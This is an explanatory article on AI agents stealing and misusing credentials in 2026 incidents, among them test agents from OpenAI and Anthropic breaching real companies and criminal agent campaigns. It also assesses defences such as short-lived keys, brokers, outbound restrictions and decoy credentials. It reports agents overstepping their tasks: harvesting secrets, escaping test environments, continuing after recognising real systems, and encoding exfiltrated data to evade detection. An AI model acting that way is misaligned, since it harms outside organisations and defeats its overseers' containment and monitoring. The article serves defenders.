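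AI agents didn't necessarily carry out these package attacks. Shai-Hulud 2, for example, was ordinary malicious software. A script could also have done the repetitive work in an attack described in The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026), which used more than 500 GitHub accounts. Wiz's *Cloud Threats Retrospective 2026* concludes that in 2025, AI mostly supported and sped up what attackers were already doing. The ARTEX cases suggest that agents had taken over more of the work by late 2026.

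### Exceeding a task and obeying a criminal

The table compares the cases in which the path of the credentials is clearest.

| Case | Who directed the agent | Credential | Where the agent or attacker found it | What it opened | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI, for a test | User tokens, then production credentials | Public dataset, then the company's servers | Private data and source code | Hugging Face, within about two days of agents reaching its servers |
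| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic, for a test | Application and infrastructure credentials | A real company's systems | Unclear, though the agent also reached production data | Anthropic, on July 24 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic, for a test | A security company's credentials | The company's package scanner | More of the company's infrastructure | Anthropic, on July 24 |
| Anthropic's research model | Anthropic, for a test | Application credentials | Public debugging page | One company's application | Anthropic, on July 24 |
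| AWS intrusion, November 2025 | An unknown attacker | AWS keys | Public storage | Administrator access to the account | Sysdig |
| AI gateways, autumn 2026 | Criminals | Model providers' keys | Exposed gateways and applications | Paid models | Amazon, during about a month of activity |
| ARTEX campaign traced by Wiz | An unknown operator | Code host login, then cluster tokens | Source of the login unknown, tokens on the victim's machines | Private code, cloud secrets and a cluster | Wiz, within about a month |

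In the first four cases, nobody had asked the agent to attack a real organisation. The laboratory could have prevented the harm by containing the agent properly, telling it which systems it was allowed to attack, or training it to stop. In the other three, the attacker wanted the agent to break in, so a model that stops when it recognises a real system would help only if the attacker used that model and couldn't deceive it. The FBI found that ARTEX operators mostly chose inexpensive Chinese models, which did not noticeably resist when the operator described the work as a security test.

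Anthropic considers its incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment, meaning that the fault was mostly in the test setup, not in what the model was trying to do. This is a fair description of the third incident, where the model stopped once it understood the situation. It's less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued in all four runs after recognising that a system was real. Anthropic also says that the lengths Mythos 5 went to "fall short of ideal behavior", whatever it believed about its environment.

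The organisation under attack can rarely tell which kind of agent it is dealing with, but it has to respond in much the same way to both. The agent logs in with a valid credential and quickly tries any others it finds. The FBI's December 5 notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), lists the use of newly discovered credentials as a common sign of an agent, along with fast decisions and rapid changes to failed requests. ("Super intelligence" is the bureau's term for AI.) Blocking the agent's address may achieve little, because the operator in Wiz's case used more than 220 addresses against a single target.

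Victims may also have little time to act on a warning. ARTEX agents generate a lot of suspicious traffic, but the FBI warns that they can finish before defenders coordinate a response. Hugging Face is the only victim in the table known to have raised the alarm itself. METR also failed to notice at first that someone was using its model key, so even experts in AI agents can miss this kind of misuse.

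### Which cases come to light

It can be hard to establish that an intruder was an AI agent. On December 3, Amazon described a visitor to a decoy server that offered made-up tools for AI agents. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the visitor took 348 milliseconds after reading the tool descriptions to choose the one that supplied cloud credentials. The visitor tested the credentials within ten seconds and carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, about one every eight seconds, without a syntax error.

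Speed alone is weak evidence that the intruder was an AI, because the thief that hrbrmstr recorded used a simple script and also tried stolen keys within ten seconds. The intruder's use of unfamiliar tools is better evidence, because a script's author couldn't have planned for them in detail, though a script could still search their descriptions for obvious words. The headline of *Профессия хакера тоже под угрозой автоматизации* ("The hacker's profession is also at risk of automation"; Antipov, 2026) sensibly calls the intruder only a "probable" AI.

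Labels on internet traffic can mislead. Markovic (2026), in *Threat actors are posing as AI crawlers to hunt for exposed credentials*, reports that attackers have pretended to be the web crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so an AI company's name on a request doesn't show that the company's software sent it. ARTEX agents often label their own work as a security test, which makes them easy to count. They may therefore be overrepresented in reports compared with agents whose operators remove the labels.

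The broadest count is *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database of attacks in which someone has stated or credibly suspected the use of AI. By November 17, it listed 289 incidents since January 2023, including 177 from 2026. Of the 289, AI ran the attack on its own in 25 and only assisted a person in 197. The database classes 146 as confirmed based on the strength of the evidence. Only 57 had reports from two or more independent publishers.

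The database counts attacks that someone noticed and wrote about, so part of the increase in 2026 may come from greater attention to AI. Security companies also tend to publish cases their products detected, and decoys record only the attackers who visit them. Undercounting is just as likely, because an agent that uses one valid key may leave nothing the owner would recognise as an attack. Anthropic's incidents would probably not have been counted if the company hadn't kept its transcripts and searched them after reading about OpenAI.

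## Limiting what a stolen key can do

One of the keys that OpenAI's agents took from Hugging Face let new machines join Hugging Face's private network. The key was reusable, had no expiry date and sat in a store that the agents could read, according to Global Nerdy's *Would hardened Tailscale have changed the Hugging Face outcome?* (2026). Tailscale, which supplied the network software, reports that the store held 136 keys and that the agents used this one to enrol 181 machines. An owner can limit a key's reuse and lifetime before anyone steals it. A single-use key would have admitted at most one machine, and an expired key would have admitted none.

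Global Nerdy's author works for NetFoundry, which competes with Tailscale. In *Hugging Face Breach*, NetFoundry argues that single-use keys reduce the damage but don't eliminate it, because a new machine still joins by presenting a credential that anyone can copy. Both companies have a product to sell, but they agree that the reusable key made the intrusion worse.

### Narrow scope

Hugging Face recommends a separate token for each use, such as one for a laptop and another for a notebook. This keeps each token's scope narrow and lets the owner cancel one without breaking the rest. On its Team and Enterprise plans, an organisation can also require an administrator to approve new fine-grained tokens before they can reach its resources.

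A credential's scope has to limit which other credentials its holder can obtain, as well as what the holder can read, because a narrow credential is effectively broad if it can be exchanged for a broad one. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent that took a Hugging Face server's identity in July could do little with it, but other agents got much further with the same kind of credential. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) explains that these agents used theirs to request tokens belonging to a storage program, and the cluster issued them as designed. The storage program could start other programs anywhere in the cluster, which gave the agents full control of eleven machines.

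According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a connector shared between clusters was mistakenly set up with full administrator rights, so a single stolen credential opened several clusters. OpenAI describes more limited access, with an administrator's view of one cluster but no permission to change it. Hugging Face has since tightened its checks on what its clusters will run.

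A check at the point of use can limit the damage from a credential that has too many permissions. The agents had a token that could change some of Hugging Face's private code, and they used it to propose a change. According to trackr.live, one of the few controls that worked was a policy on what the build system may run, which kept harmful edits to the build scripts from taking effect.

The best figures on narrower scope still come from the 2009 Heat-ray study, in which 78 changes more than halved the number of machines in one organisation that would be dangerous starting points for an intruder. The researchers calculated this from real logins and permissions, so it is good evidence that access shrinks, but it doesn't measure how much less intruders steal. The Hugging Face case is a single incident and gives evidence both for and against the value of narrower scope.

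### Expiry and credentials issued to a job

Expiry ends a credential's life even if nobody notices the leak. How much this helps depends on how soon a thief tries the credential. Suppose it lasts *L* minutes, leaks at a random moment in its life, and a thief tries it *D* minutes later. Then:

*chance that it still works = 1 − D/L, or zero if D is longer than L*

In Entro's experiment, thieves took 17 minutes on average to try a key posted in public. After that delay, a one-hour credential would work 72% of the time and a 15-minute credential never would. But a thief who tries a 15-minute credential ten seconds after taking it would succeed about 99% of the time. Short lifetimes therefore help most with keys left in old notebooks and datasets, and do little against an intruder who is already on the machine and can take each replacement as it arrives.

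Evidence from many organisations supports using expiry to limit the harm from old leaks. GitGuardian and Google studied a million leaked private keys, of which roughly 22,000 belonged to a valid website certificate when they leaked. By September 2025, only 2,600 certificates were still valid, or about one for every nine of those keys. By contrast, almost two-thirds of the ordinary secrets that GitGuardian confirmed in 2022 still worked in January 2026. The comparison is rough, because the leaks happened at different times, one key can have several certificates, and owners revoke some certificates early. Still, the gap is large, and the obvious difference is that certificates expire automatically.

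Many systems allow tokens to last far longer than they need to. The 2012 internet standard for bearer tokens advised issuers to limit them to an hour or less. The tokens that agents requested inside Hugging Face's cluster lasted 24 hours, and on July 9 OpenAI's package registry issued agents anonymous access tokens that were valid for a year.

A job can also run without a stored key. When it starts, it asks its cloud platform for a signed statement of its identity. The service it needs checks the signature and gives it a short-lived credential with the rights assigned to that job. Tailscale argues in a post excerpted in skybrian-links' *Tailscale didn't stop the Hugging Face intrusion* that this would have removed the need for the network key that was stolen. Hugging Face offers a similar exchange for automated jobs and can limit the resulting token to one repository.

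Tailscale is arguing for its own product, but a key that isn't stored can't be found in a notebook or secret store. An intruder who controls the running job can still request an identity statement in the job's name.

Token expiry offers no protection once someone steals a signing key, because the thief can make new tokens at any time, as agents did with keys from Hugging Face and OpenAI. As trackr.live points out, the issuer has no record of these tokens because it didn't create them.

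A company can keep its signing key in special hardware or a cloud service that signs requests without revealing the key. An intruder who controls a program allowed to request signatures can still get false tokens signed, so trackr.live recommends a separate checker that refuses requests for unusual rights or lifetimes. Replacing a stolen signing key may also take hours to take full effect, because other services can keep trusting the old key until they refresh their stored copies. For guidance on managing cryptographic keys, trackr.live points to SC-12 in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security controls.

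### Tying a credential to a network or machine

Some services accept a credential only from approved internet addresses. On July 11, agents were using Hugging Face's temporary cloud credentials from outside the company, according to Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026). Such a restriction would have blocked those requests, but the agents could then have used the credentials from the compromised servers, whose addresses would have had to be approved.

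Hugging Face had a network rule for its source code, which seems to have delayed the agents. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents found a code credential at 19:32 UTC on July 11 and downloaded the private repositories through the company's VPN at 00:50 on July 13, about 29 hours later. The agents did other things in between, so the rule probably accounts for only part of the delay. The rule failed because agents had also found the VPN key.

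A chip in the machine can store a credential so that nobody can copy it out. An intruder can then use the credential only on that machine. Tailscale offers this protection but turned it off by default on Linux and Windows because the chips caused problems on some users' hardware.

A token can also specify the one service that should accept it. This stops a thief from using it with a different service, but it doesn't constrain anyone who can request new tokens or has the signing key. The case for all these restrictions rests on reasoning and a single incident. The restrictions suit servers with fixed addresses better than researchers, who may move between a laptop, a hosted notebook and rented GPUs in one afternoon.

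### Spending caps and separate accounts

A spending cap works even when the provider can't tell a thief from the owner. A quota, such as a limit of ten GPUs at once, slows the spending and leaves more time to notice it. The case for both rests on calculations from single incidents. For example, a $500 cap, enforced immediately, would have prevented more than 99% of the $82,314 Gemini bill in Mexico.

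A spending cap would have been harder to set at METR. The thief used about $600,000 worth of credits in three weeks, and a cap of $5,000 a day would have reduced that to about $105,000. But METR's staff often run very large tests, so a low cap on a shared key could have stopped their own work first. A separate key with a small cap for the researcher's side project would have avoided this problem, if the provider had allowed limits on that type of key.

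A monthly spending cap also creates a risk, because someone who steals a key can spend up to the cap and shut down the owner's service until the next month. Giving each project its own key and cap limits the outage to one project.

Keeping experiments and production in separate accounts stops a thief who gets into one from reaching the data in the other. The METR researcher had no access to confidential information or unreleased models, so the thief gained no access to them either. OpenAI reports that the July events in its research systems did not affect customer data or its products. Separation may have helped there, but the agents were looking for test answers and had little reason to seek customer data. These two incidents are limited evidence of how well separation works.

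Separating accounts fails when one credential gives access to several of them, as Hugging Face's shared connector did. In the November 2025 AWS intrusion, the attacker would have been able to read less if the AI work had been in a separate account.

### Keeping keys away from agents

A broker lets an agent use a service without holding the key. The agent sends its request to the broker, which checks it, adds the key and passes it on. Because the agent never has the key, hostile instructions on a web page can't make the agent reveal it. Tailscale, which sells a broker, says its product would have prevented the agents from reading the 136 keys at Hugging Face and would have recorded every attempt to use one. This is an inference, since the product wasn't in place there. Tailscale also says most of its customers haven't looked at the product yet.

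Anyone who takes control of an agent can still send requests through its broker. At METR, the attacker got an agent to reveal its key and used that key for three weeks. If a broker had held the key, the attacker would have needed continued access to the agent or its machine. Closing that access could then have ended the theft, even if no one at METR knew about the stolen calls.

A broker is also an attractive target, like the AI gateways that criminals' agents have been searching for, so it needs rules about which calls each agent may make and how much it may spend. Without these rules, any agent can still use all of the company's keys, even though they are stored more safely.

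Giving each run its own credential lets operators see which run sent a request and stop only that run. In the one relevant incident, OpenAI removed a shared registry credential, but its agents soon managed without it. The incident mainly shows that better credentials can't protect a service that accepts anonymous requests.

Agents can share credentials even when each has its own. If one agent posts its credential where others can read it, they can all use it unless the service checks which machine is presenting it. Because of this risk, the credential should also expire when the run ends. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, goes beyond credentials in its *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) and recommends treating every agent as a privileged insider with firm limits.

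### Restricting outbound connections

Outbound restrictions limit which machines an agent can contact. On July 9, an agent took over the machine that hosted its test environment and tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. The agent then reached the internet by exploiting the package registry, which it was allowed to contact and which had internet access.

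Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls this a classic isolation failure because every agent could reach the same networked component. That seems right, since a list of permitted destinations is only as restrictive as the most capable service on it.

OpenAI first responded by blocking all outbound access from these environments and removing the registry from them. It is now limiting connections to approved destinations and enforcing the limits at two independent layers. It has also added controls to stop programs from changing their own network boundaries. On July 19, agents had used stolen credentials to create entry points that may have exposed part of the research infrastructure to the internet.

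Hugging Face faced a different problem, because its compromised servers had legitimate reasons to contact the outside world. They collected the agents' instructions from a public dataset on Hugging Face itself, so blocking suspicious websites would not have prevented this. Searching the traffic for stolen secrets is also unreliable. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets, because the agents had encoded their messages. After the intrusion, Hugging Face blocked programs in its clusters from contacting the cloud service that supplies each machine's credentials.

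Anthropic's three incidents are the clearest support for restricting outbound traffic, because a working block on the test machines would have prevented all three. These are still single incidents, and the restrictions protect outsiders only from agents whose operators apply them, which a criminal has no reason to do.

### Canary tokens and identity alerts

Canary tokens, or decoy keys, are good at catching an intruder who tries many keys. Suppose Hugging Face had added 14 decoys to the store of 136 keys, and an agent tried them all in random order. There would be about a 9% chance that the first key was a decoy, but an 88% chance that the first 20 included at least one. But an agent that chooses keys by name might never try a decoy.

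Decoys have detected thieves in several deployments. Canary tokens in two million prompts revealed three breaches at AI providers, and Amazon's decoy servers exposed a campaign that used stolen model keys. These deployments measured detection but did not compare the losses of organisations with and without decoys.

Rob T. Lee, a former chief of research at the SANS Institute who co-wrote the Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem, argues that agents can't easily tell real credentials from fake ones. Lee recommends spreading decoy credentials widely to slow agents down and give defenders a reliable alarm. OpenAI is adding decoys too. Agents may learn to recognise carelessly made decoys, but they would lose time checking.

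An identity alert flags unusual use of a real credential, such as a server suddenly requesting a token for a program it isn't running. OpenAI's agents had read 956 secrets within two hours and forty minutes of the alert on July 19, but staff took more than five hours to begin stopping the evaluation.

Several systems at Hugging Face detected signs of the intrusion, but the combined alert's priority was too low to page the on-call team. An opinion piece in CyberScoop concludes that detection limited the damage but didn't stop the attack. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Hack was Cheap Persistence at Work* calls the critical measure "time to conviction", roughly how long defenders take to become sure they are under attack.

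More alerts can lengthen that time. trackr.live warns that ordinary software requests tokens constantly, so a team that gets an alert for every request will mute the alerts within a day. It recommends looking for suspicious combinations, such as a program that lists its own permissions and then reads secrets.

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when its monitors find worrying behaviour in an agent's reasoning or actions. If the staff can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. If these deadlines had applied to the July 19 alert, the evaluation would have stopped within about an hour, well before the agents had finished reading the secrets.

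OpenAI also says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved the monitoring with the benefit of hindsight. A victim can't use this method because it can't see the intruding agent's reasoning.

### The measures against recorded incidents

The table compares the measures across six incidents. "Stopped" means the measure would probably have prevented the use of the credential or the access it gave. "Limited" means it would have reduced or shortened the harm. The entries are judgements based on published accounts, assuming that the measure worked as intended and that someone acted on any alarm.

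| Measure | 14 Hugging Face user tokens | Hugging Face production credentials | Open application on Modal | METR's model key | AWS keys in public storage, 2025 | Claude Mythos 5 and the package scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Limited | Limited | No effect | Limited | Limited | Limited |
| Expiry or short-lived credentials | Stopped | Limited | No effect | Limited | Stopped | Limited |
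| Network or machine binding | Stopped | Limited | No effect | Limited | Stopped | Limited |
| Spending cap | No effect | No effect | No effect | Limited | No effect | No effect |
| Separate accounts | No effect | Limited | No effect | Limited | Limited | Limited |
| Broker | Unclear | Limited | No effect | Limited | Unclear | Limited |
| Outbound restrictions on the agent | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | No effect | No effect | Stopped |
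| Canary tokens and identity alerts | Limited | Limited | No effect | Limited | Limited | Limited |

The application on Modal had no authentication at the address the agents attacked, so better token handling would not have stopped them. It needed a login requirement and a fix for the flaw that let outsiders run code. OpenAI could have stopped its own agents from reaching the application, but it would still have been open to a criminal's agent.

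The outbound row holds only if the restrictions have no gaps, and OpenAI's restrictions failed in July. For the 14 user tokens, "stopped" refers only to the use of those tokens. The agents might still have found other tokens or opened an account.

Expiry helps most in the two incidents where keys had probably been public for some time before anyone used them, although neither account says how long. It helps less where an intruder took credentials from a running system. Spending caps help in only one incident, but it was the most expensive theft of model access among the recorded cases.

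### Do these measures matter against unknown flaws?

Careful handling of credentials may not stop an agent that can find flaws nobody knew about. The Cloud Security Alliance argues that basic security hygiene alone can't stop autonomous agents. For example, OpenAI removed its registry's shared credential and blocked the flaw that agents had used with it, but the agents found other flaws.

However, the intrusion at Hugging Face depended only partly on unknown flaws. Flaws got the agents onto the servers, but the credentials they found there largely determined how far they could go. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) describes the agents' escalation as a short series of credential reads, none of which required defeating an authentication control. Delinea sells tools for managing privileged access, so this conclusion suits its business, but Hugging Face's own account agrees. Extracts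 from its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), reproduced in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, attribute the intrusion to familiar weaknesses, including overly broad access and long-lived credentials. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions and found that most of them led nowhere.

Similarly, OpenAI considers least privilege, separation and strong authentication "as vital as ever" but recommends several independent controls for each security goal, warning against relying on any single one.

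Two controls give more protection together when they fail independently. Suppose each stops 90% of attempts. If their failures are independent, 1% of attempts get past both, but if anything that defeats one also defeats the other, 10% do. Hugging Face's network rule and its code credential were closer to the second case because the agents found the keys to both in the same place.

Even a 1% success rate is dangerous when an agent keeps trying, because 100 independent attempts give it a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't fully independent, since an agent may repeat the same mistake or learn from it, but persistence clearly favours the attacker. Additional controls mostly delay the agent, which helps only if someone notices the failed attempts and shuts it out.

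The closest thing to a controlled study tested agents' instructions rather than limits on their credentials. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's public products instead of the lighter prompts used in research. Using that setup could be an easy safeguard for a laboratory's own tests. It would not stop a criminal who writes the agent's instructions, so organisations that might be attacked still have to limit what their credentials can do.

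### What the measures cost

Restricting keys can disrupt legitimate work. When an organisation on Hugging Face starts to require fine-grained tokens, the hub rejects every classic token used on the organisation's resources, including tokens in forgotten scripts, which can then stop working. Requiring approval for new tokens makes researchers wait. A training run that lasts for weeks has to renew a short-lived credential many times, and one failed renewal could interrupt it. Moving a signing key into a cloud service adds a remote call each time a system issues a token, so an outage at that service can prevent people and programs from logging in.

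The work of changing old systems may be the biggest obstacle. Tailscale says that stores that hold a permanent key and hand out only temporary ones take a lot of work to set up and maintain, and adds, "When security requires work, people don't do it." Setting an expiry date on a new key takes a few seconds, but replacing an old key means finding every program that depends on it.

As part of its response, OpenAI delayed its frontier training runs, and SiliconANGLE's *New details on OpenAI/Hugging Face attack emerge* (2026) reports that it temporarily scaled back research. Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, according to the SANS Institute, because responders couldn't distinguish the agents' scattered test code from real malware. These are effects of recovering from an intrusion, and OpenAI's report doesn't include the cost of its new controls.
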